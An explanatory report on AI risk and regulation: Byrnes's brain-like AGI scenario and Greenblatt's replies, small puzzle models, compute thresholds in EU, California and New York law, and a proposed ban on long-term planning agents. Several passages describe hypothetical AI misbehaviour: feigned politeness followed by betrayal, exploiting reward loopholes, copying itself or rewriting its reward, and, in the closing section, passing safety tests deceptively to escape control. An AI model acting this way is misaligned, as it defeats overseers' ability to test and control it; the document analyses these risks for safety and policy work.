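LeCun's guardrails would do little about surveillance or weapons, because the developer chooses the system's objectives. A world model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can help a car avoid them or a drone hit them, and an army that builds such a drone can leave out the guardrails.

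## Brain-like AGI: Steven Byrnes's scenario

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design and of Silver and Sutton's agents, expects superintelligence to come from a system that learns the way the human brain does. He calls it brain-like AGI. Nobody has invented it yet, and he hopes nobody will until people know how to make it safe. Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. He describes this scenario in two essays from June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence, and "doom" here means human extinction.

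Byrnes calls an AGI brain-like if its learning algorithm resembles the brain's. It needn't copy anyone's brain neuron by neuron or have human drives. He classes the algorithm as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns a world model and plans with it (model-based), and one part proposes actions while another estimates how well they will turn out (actor-critic). Byrnes compares it to MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learned the effects of its moves without being given the rules.

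Byrnes claims that brain-like AGI would arrive suddenly and cheaply, and that it would not care about people unless someone finds a way to make it care. Either claim could be true without the other.

### One decision, step by step

The parts are much like LeCun's, with a reward in place of a cost. Suppose programmers build a robot whose reward function gives it points for eating ice cream. It sees a man called Ahmed join a queue. (Ahmed is Byrnes's example, but the robot and the numbers are invented.)

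1. The world model learns from what it sees. People who stand in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes, and nobody objects.
2. The planner proposes some options, such as joining the queue, pushing to the front or walking on. The world model predicts what would follow from each.
3. The critic scores the predictions. Joining gets 6, pushing in gets 4 because it may start a fight, and walking on gets 0. The robot joins the queue.
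4. The robot eats, and the reward function returns 8. In people, Byrnes thinks, this is mainly the job of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make food pleasant to a hungry person and injuries painful.
5. The critic moves its estimate towards the result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new score for joining is 6 + 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 6.2.

The planner has to rely on the critic because the reward arrives only after the robot has acted. Like Cohen, Byrnes expects continued learning to correct most goal misgeneralisation, with two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as rewriting the reward function or sending a copy of the system to another computer. The second is that an agent may avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as people refuse an addictive drug.

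### Why it might arrive suddenly

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design, without any modification to it. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found and LLMs don't have.

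Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card could run human-level AGI and train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²², far below the compute thresholds in frontier AI laws. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ ordinary training operations per second, so ten of them would take at least 23 days, which roughly fits his estimate. A single gaming card would take years to do that much computation, so training on one card would require an even more efficient algorithm.

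Byrnes also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive brain-like AI from ASI. Before that first system, the approach would look like an obscure academic niche. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to ASI, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes expects the gap to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all if one training run takes the system all the way to ASI. The developers might have a superintelligence before they release a product.

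This follows from his view of where abilities come from. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks that imitation gives an LLM human knowledge quickly but does little to take it beyond that. A brain-like system has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, so most of the work is done by the time it reaches human level. Developers could then make it bigger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn. Byrnes points out that children who grew up without a grammatical language to copy have created new ones, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

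He dates all this to "probably 5 to 25 years" after 2025 and doesn't claim much confidence in the range.

### Ryan Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered *Foom & Doom 1* in a comment. He mainly argues that a weaker version of any new paradigm will come first, and that developers will run it on their largest clusters and probably combine it with LLMs. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. His argument doesn't depend on LLMs reaching ASI.

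A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from that core to today's models took many years of work.

He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and programs that used imitation and human rules of thumb played quite well before AlphaZero. Even AlphaZero needed a lot of compute to pass through that range. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing ability. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5) would then take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For general AI around the level of top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that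 rate held for the entire gain of 5.5 standard deviations, it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or roughly 40,000 times as much compute.

Finally, developers could also train a brain-like learner to imitate humans. With 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation training on the best human data, it would probably become useful earlier, while it was still well short of superhuman.

Byrnes disagrees about the value of imitation. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she might reply "huh?" and learn from the answer. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way. Byrnes expects a system with such a module to be no better than an LLM. He accepts that weaker versions of brain-like AI will come first, but thinks few people will notice them because they won't do anything LLMs can't. He compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors.

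Greenblatt replied that this comparison supports his own view, since it suggests that LLMs will automate a lot of human work first and that the new paradigm, using vast computing resources, will then overtake the best people over a year or two. He also thinks that people do learn from imitation, whatever one calls it, and that what matters is whether developers can find some use for human data, regardless of whether the brain's own algorithm can.

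Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each step must have been useful on its own. A third pointed out that this doesn't settle the matter, because although engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that worked, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt has the stronger case on compute. Ineffable Intelligence already has a cloud partner and funding from investors, so a promising new method would probably get a large cluster long before anyone made it efficient enough for a gaming GPU. Byrnes has the better argument about how much warning people would get. As LLMs improve, a new paradigm has to do more to impress anyone, so it may be closer to superintelligence by the time people take it seriously.

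In 2026, Byrnes gave another answer to the claim that efficiency improves slowly. He argued that the usual story, in which a long series of improvements made LLMs many orders of magnitude more efficient, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he attributed it to LLMs' reliance on data and compute, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

### Small models that solve puzzles

If very little compute is enough for general intelligence, small research models might show early signs of it. The best-known candidate is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter model that the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025 and described as inspired by the brain. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid.

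HRM has a slow module that plans and a fast module that works out details. An outer loop feeds the model's answer back in for it to improve, and the model learns when to stop. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published that August by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reports tests of which of these features mattered. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

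The researchers then replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The outer loop mattered much more. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Revision mainly helped during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

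HRM also learned less about puzzles in general than its score suggests. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. When HRM answers, it receives an identification code for the puzzle instead of the worked examples, and applies the rule it learned for that code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose code it never saw in training.

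Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, later simplified the design with the Tiny Recursive Model. This model also depends on codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to zero when the correct code was replaced with a blank or random one. Taking a majority vote over 1,000 attempts added 10.75 points to the score. The model reached most of its accuracy on the first step of its recursion, and the later steps added less.

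These results show that a small network can learn particular puzzles from very little data. They are weak evidence that general intelligence could be built with few resources, because the models learn one narrow kind of task at a time, as AlphaZero did. They are also not much evidence against Byrnes's view, since he never said that HRM was the missing algorithm.

He bases his estimate mostly on the brain itself. By a common estimate, the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. A program that fits on the card would have to do what the cortex does while storing far less than one number per synapse. This could be possible, because many synapses may be redundant or serve the body rather than thought, but no existing system comes close to demonstrating it.

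### A forecast for February 2026

HRM inspired a forecast in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post gave a probability of about 75% that, before 1 February 2026, a new kind of model would match GPT-4's language abilities with at most a tenth of its parameters and without adapting or copying an existing transformer. According to the post, the model would probably come from a small lab such as Sapient and keep learning as it was used.

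Readers were sceptical, and a prediction market on the question stood at 12% and later 9%. One commenter noted that the size condition was easy to meet, because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters and ordinary open models with about 70 billion already seemed as good. The hard part was meeting it with a different design. After ARC Prize published its analysis and OpenAI released GPT-5, the forecaster said that the prediction was now less likely to come true but that this line of research was still worrying.

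The forecast appears to have failed. Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced a language model, HRM-Text, on 18 May, three and a half months after the deadline. It has 1 billion parameters, and according to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the company trained it from scratch on structured public datasets. Sapient advertises "competitive" performance with as little as a thousandth of the training text that leading models need. That is a company's claim about its own product, and less text doesn't mean proportionally less compute, because a recurrent model runs the same layers many times. Still, HRM-Text shows that the HRM design can be adapted to language, which some commenters had doubted.

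### Why it might not care about people

Byrnes's claim about misalignment doesn't depend on how quickly or cheaply brain-like AGI arrives. He starts by asking why a capable AI produces a particular output. For an LLM, he says, the explanation is 99% that a person would have written something similar in the same situation. For a brain-like AGI, it would be 99% that the output is part of a plan the system wants to carry out, and that it learned to want this from its rewards.

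He illustrates the figure for LLMs with a hard mathematical proof. A network with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, training on people's ratings to 1%, and RL on checkable problems to 30%. These numbers are guesses, but if they are right, imitation accounts for 47 of the 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

In an LLM, imitation turns an observation directly into behaviour, but people don't work this way. Someone who sees a person skateboarding may take it up if they admire that person, or be put off if they despise them. Byrnes concludes that people imitate each other when they want to, and that this desire comes from their reward function.

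The ice-cream robot learned from Ahmed that the queue leads to ice cream. It may also have learned that Ahmed is hungry and would be upset if someone pushed in. But nothing in its reward function makes it care about Ahmed's feelings, so it treats them only as facts to use in its plans. Hunters similarly understand what an animal wants without wanting the animal to get it. Byrnes thinks any agent without social drives is naturally like this, and that people find it hard to imagine because nearly everyone has those drives. Such an AI would be polite while that helped it achieve its goals, and would betray people when it no longer did.

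This is also why he is fairly relaxed about today's LLMs. Decent behaviour in human text is mostly sincere, so an LLM that imitates it is mostly sincere too. People's ratings can't distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that would stop when an opportunity arose, so training on them leaves the balance between the two about the same. Byrnes thinks RL on checkable tasks shifts the balance away from sincere kindness, because it rewards whatever succeeds. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. A brain-like AGI would not start with any sincere kindness from human text.

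Developers could train a network to recognise good behaviour and use its scores as the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail, because the scores can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". An LLM trained too hard to maximise such scores produces nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, but he expects a powerful planner to find a loophole and exploit it competently.

Byrnes thinks having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones wouldn't help much. Suppose an AI has spent six months building up a company. A supervisor that checks one in a thousand of its decisions can't judge them without knowing what the AI learned in those six months, so the supervisor would have to redo most of the work. The AI's motives may also change as it learns, so passing a test today is weak evidence of what its motives will be next year.

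The argument is persuasive for a system that learns only from its own rewards. But it assumes that developers won't mix in imitation, which Greenblatt disputes. Developers would probably include imitation of people if it made an early brain-like system more useful, and the system might then pick up some human decency along with human knowledge. They would leave it out if Byrnes is right that it would only hold the system back.

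### A reward function for kindness

Byrnes's best evidence that the problem can be solved is people. In his view, people are also RL systems, and most of them care about others. He suspects that the genome makes them care with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he has spent years trying to work out what those lines are. He is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, partly because programmers would write the AI's reward function themselves, whereas evolution could shape human desires only indirectly.

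The reward function Byrnes has in mind, which he calls "non-behaviorist", would respond to what the system is thinking as well as to what it visibly does. Rewarding visible behaviour alone brings back the problem of the system learning to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave well.

In notes from July 2026, Byrnes focuses on two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. He thinks this drive alone would lead to the heroin scenario he described for LeCun's design. Approval Reward makes it feel good to be someone others would approve of. It makes people proud of being honest and leads them to respect what others want, which could restrain the push to maximise pleasure.

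Byrnes lists several ways in which this could still go wrong:

- The AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or fail to extend it to people.
- A drive for approval might keep an agent honest only while there is some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence could remove.
- The AI might respect social norms while slowly changing them, until they allowed what it wanted all along.

Byrnes thinks a robust sense of virtue is possible but would not appear automatically, and nobody knows how strong each drive should be. Human drives also developed in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, so copying them exactly might not produce the same behaviour. Even with his best ideas so far, he thinks this scenario would probably end in extinction. In early 2026 he put the overall chance of doom at about 90%, but warned against reading too much into the number.

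The progress of LLMs has not changed Byrnes's mind about the next paradigm. He admitted in early 2026 that he would probably not have predicted how much they can do, and he has stopped saying that they will plateau. But he doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed off for thousands of years with no new data, would invent science as people did. They can reason about a new idea in their working text, but he thinks they can't keep building new ideas into their parameters without locking in mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence against his view, but each game is short and doesn't test whether LLMs could accumulate discoveries over centuries.

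### What it would mean for governance

Byrnes expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train an ASI. Knowing the location of every large data centre and what code was running there would help governments only slightly. A ban on secret, closed-source development wouldn't help much either, because it would spread the method faster and a small group with a few chips could ignore the ban.

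Stopping the research earlier would be harder still. Byrnes thinks researchers will make progress toward brain-like AGI by experimenting with toy models and publishing the results online. He considers regulating such work too unlikely to be worth discussing, and recalls that an algorithm spread despite US export restrictions, which the courts struck down.

He also worries about campaigns against AI that focus on LLMs, because researchers who want to replace LLMs can agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safe alternative. LeCun's promise of safety by design shows how attractive this message can be. Byrnes says that nearly all of those doing the most dangerous research already describe it with words like "controllability" and "robustness". He believes that most of them are sincere, which makes them more convincing to regulators.

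Byrnes supports a few modest measures. Governments could announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and some form of liability might help. A group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to test its system, but he expects it to gain only months this way. He gives the most importance to working out alignment and test procedures now, while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant.

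Much of this pessimism depends on the low-compute claim. If Greenblatt is right that the first capable versions will need big clusters, a government that monitors data centres would have a chance to see them, and perhaps a year or more to act before the method needed little compute. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, who campaigns for an international AI treaty, suggested estimating how much compute, memory and money a dangerous system would need, and planning hardware controls for the most likely answers. Such estimates would be useful whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right, because chip controls might still work if a training run needs thousands of chips but would be nearly useless if it needs ten.

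## Which AI systems the EU, California and New York laws cover

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are three of the main laws on highly capable AI. None covers only LLMs, but all three use training compute to identify the models whose developers have the strictest duties. If Byrnes is right, someone could train a superintelligence with far less compute than any of the laws' thresholds. A system can also fall outside the laws because it doesn't produce language, its developer earns too little, or it isn't on the market yet.

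### The EU's AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act defines an AI system very broadly, as roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence the physical or virtual world. A Q-learner infers a price from earlier prices, and Evo 2 infers the next letter of DNA, so both are AI systems. But the Act imposes few duties for most AI systems unless people use them in certain sensitive areas.

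EU law places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used. The legal definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), covers a model that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. Large-scale self-supervised training, the first stage of training an LLM, is only one example the definition gives of how such a model might be made. An agent trained entirely by trial and error would also qualify if it were general enough.

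It is hard to judge how general a model is, so the Commission added an indicative test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if

1. its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and
2. it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of what falls outside the definition include models trained only to play chess or video games, or only to model the weather or physical systems, even if training used 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech passes the test with that much compute but also falls outside the definition, because it has just one skill.

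The test can also wrongly exclude general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that a model below the compute threshold may still be general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Prighter's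 *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the model's size, data, compute, and kinds of input and output. The recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya adds its number of users and level of autonomy.

So the law can cover a very capable model that took little compute, but the Commission may not know about it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission, only crossing that threshold, or heavily modifying a model that has crossed it, currently triggers this duty. A developer who matched the best models with 10²² FLOP would have the same safety duties as OpenAI, but would not have to tell the Commission about the model.

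The definition also leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some internal use counts as putting a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company sells. But a lab that trained an agent in a simulation and sold nothing would probably be outside the rules. This matters for Byrnes's scenario, where developers might have a superintelligence before they release a product.

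Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August and asked some of the most advanced developers about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

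California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 does not let officials designate a model below the threshold.

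California's law requires anyone who trains a frontier model to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and to publish a short report when releasing the model. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from using its models internally, so the law can apply well before a model goes on sale.

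SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. None of this requires language, so the definition would fit many non-LLM systems. A dangerous RL agent would fall outside the law because it was trained with too little compute or too narrowly, not because of the kind of harm it did.

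The revenue condition would also exempt some very well-funded companies. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, but investment doesn't count as revenue, and the company may have nothing to sell for about five years. It would not have to publish a safety framework even if it trained a general model with 10²⁷ operations.

New York's original RAISE Act might have covered such a company, because it defined a large developer by spending. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, a large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. The original law also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities.

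New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending condition with the $500 million revenue condition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it uses California's three-part definition of a foundation model and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

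### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden either state's law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a civil liberties group's objection that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

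A House draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would cover only developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations, but it would bar states from imposing new duties on "artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If courts took that phrase to include developers below the threshold, states could not impose new duties in these areas on developers the act doesn't cover.

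In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a rewritten bill that would let stronger state laws stay in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Four systems under these definitions

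| System | EU's indicative test | EU's legal definition of a general-purpose model | 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Fails, because it doesn't generate language | Probably not met | About 45 times too little compute |
| RL agent trained on games | Fails, if it doesn't generate language | Met only if its skills are general | Depends on the training run |
| Robot world model like V-JEPA 2 | Fails, because it predicts representations | Probably not met | Depends on the training run |
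| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Fails, because it uses too little compute | Met, once on the market | About 30,000 times too little compute |

**Evo 2.** The Commission's guidelines give a formula for the training compute of some language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Evo 2 has a different architecture, but the formula should give a rough answer if each DNA letter counts as a token:

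6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the EU's lower threshold, but the model fails the indicative test because it generates DNA sequences. These don't let it communicate or reason in the way the Commission had in mind, though one could argue that a string of As, Cs, Gs and Ts is text.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was much better suited to Evo 2 than these later laws. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 far exceeds. The order required reports rather than safeguards, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Legislators can still use its approach of setting a lower compute threshold for narrow models that may be dangerous at a smaller size.

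An agent that only plays chess is outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it uses. Silver's superlearner, if it worked, would meet the legal definition even if it never wrote a sentence, because it could move from games to engineering and medicine. The indicative test would suggest the opposite, so someone would have to recognize that the definition applied. American courts might also have to decide whether millions of simulated games are a "broad data set".

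V-JEPA 2, a world model for robots, looks much like the Commission's example of a model of physical systems. A rival design that generated video from a written prompt would meet the indicative test if it were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, even if both models did the same job in a robot. LeCun chose to predict representations instead of pixels for technical reasons, but that choice could also reduce a developer's legal duties.

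**Byrnes's AGI.** The Commission has another formula for training compute, which multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Suppose one gaming card performs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and runs at full speed for a year:

1 × (3.2 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁴ × 1 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This is about 1/30 of 10²³ FLOP, 1/3,000 of 10²⁵ and 1/30,000 of 10²⁶, so the card would have to run for about 30 years to reach the lowest threshold. Even Byrnes's more practical estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP is a fifth of that threshold. The system would still meet the EU's legal definition once it was on the market, because an AGI is general by definition. It would not be a frontier model under California or New York law.

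### Why legislators chose compute

A law needs a test that people can apply before harm happens. Compute can serve as that test because developers plan it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The European Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in the estimate.

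Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 230 days on 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, and the developer would need a large data centre and a lot of electricity. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

A high threshold also spares small firms and universities. The Commission's draft guidelines set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that its examples of smaller models came from non-commercial research groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is sensible for LLMs, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that at least 201 models were still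 above the threshold by Epoch AI's count. But Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to start as an obscure academic niche, so the change excludes the kind of research that worries him most.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. For now, SB 53 does not require companies that have never trained a frontier model to report safety incidents. It only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

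### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold works only as long as models' abilities rise with the compute used to train them. An efficient new algorithm would break this link, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, already weakens it. Under the EU's guidelines, developers of a distilled model don't have to count the compute used to train the larger model.

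The EU's rules for counting training compute also fit LLMs better than agents. Developers must include the compute they use to generate private training data, so AlphaZero's games against itself would count. But they can leave out auxiliary models such as value functions, which predict future reward. Developers can discard a value function after training an LLM, whereas the critic in LeCun's design does a similar job for as long as the agent operates. It is unclear whether a developer could leave the critic out of the total.

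None of these thresholds counts the compute that a system uses when it acts, such as AlphaZero's search during a match.

Someone can also turn a predictor into an agent with very little training. Under the European Commission's guidance, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. V-JEPA 2's robot training probably used far less.

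The political pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, warned in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold was unchanged in July. Raising it would exempt ordinary LLMs, but it would also let efficient systems use even more compute without being covered. Lowering it enough to cover Byrnes's AGI would also cover thousands of harmless models. Cohen and others have proposed using the ability to plan over a long horizon as the trigger instead.

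### Rules based on use

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems avoid the problem because they have no compute threshold. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Developers in both groups must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

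These rules would cover some of the systems that the other definitions miss. AMI Labs wants to work in industrial control and healthcare, and a world model that helped to run a power grid or a surgical robot could well count as high-risk. The list also includes pricing in life and health insurance, so the rules would cover a Q-learner that set health premiums but not the same program setting petrol prices.

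But a list of uses covers only dangers that come from an intended use. It does not cover a terrorist who designs a virus with Evo 2, or a lab that trains a superlearner in a simulation, even if the agent later escapes. The high-risk rules are the best in the three laws for narrow systems with a known purpose. The EU's power to designate individual models is more useful for a new kind of general intelligence, provided the Commission learns of the model in time.

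### Voluntary commitments

Developers can also promise to do more than the law requires. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with a chapter on safety and security for models that pose systemic risk. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the LLM developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

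Signing the code helps these companies show that they comply with duties they already have. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have much less to gain from signing until they put a general-purpose model on the market. They might still want to publish safety commitments to attract staff or reassure future customers, especially hospitals and factories. But it is hard to hold AMI Labs to its promise of "controllable and safe" systems unless there is a published standard for the guardrails. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only by developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

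## The proposal to prohibit long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a law banning highly capable agents that plan far ahead. The compute thresholds in existing laws don't depend on how a system chooses its actions, but this ban would. It isn't aimed at language models and would apply equally to Silver's superlearner or Byrnes's brain-like AGI.

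### Which systems count

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy podcast that the main example in current research is an RL agent trained to pursue long-term goals. But the definition doesn't mention reward, so LeCun's planner would also qualify if it optimized plans spanning months rather than seconds.

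The definition also applies whether or not the agent's goal is good. Cohen thinks that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent". He wants to prohibit all long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability because nobody knows how to build or recognise the good ones.

The definition excludes Evo 2 because it doesn't plan. It also excludes Cohen's agent in a sealed room, which maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. Bengio's Scientist AI would be permitted as long as nobody attached a planner to it.

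Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. Predicting the next word of an essay might take more intelligence than writing the essay did, but the system's output would advance a goal only about as well as the human writer's text. He accepts that someone might retrain such a system towards another objective and unlock abilities it hadn't shown while imitating people. A developer could therefore turn an exempt system into a prohibited one with a single training run.

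### Why a test might prove nothing

An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to stop people from withholding it. Regulators usually require tests for a possible danger, but Cohen and his co-authors argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this one in a sufficiently capable agent.

1. A regulator wants to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could.
2. The most direct test is to give the agent a real opportunity. If it takes the opportunity, people may be unable to stop it, so the test is as dangerous as releasing the agent.
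3. The tester therefore builds a fake opportunity, such as a simulated computer network in which an escape has no effect.
4. An agent that takes the simulation for the real world may try to escape, and the tester can shut it down.
5. An agent that recognises the simulation can work out that people will release it only if it passes. It then has a reason to behave well, whatever it would do afterwards.

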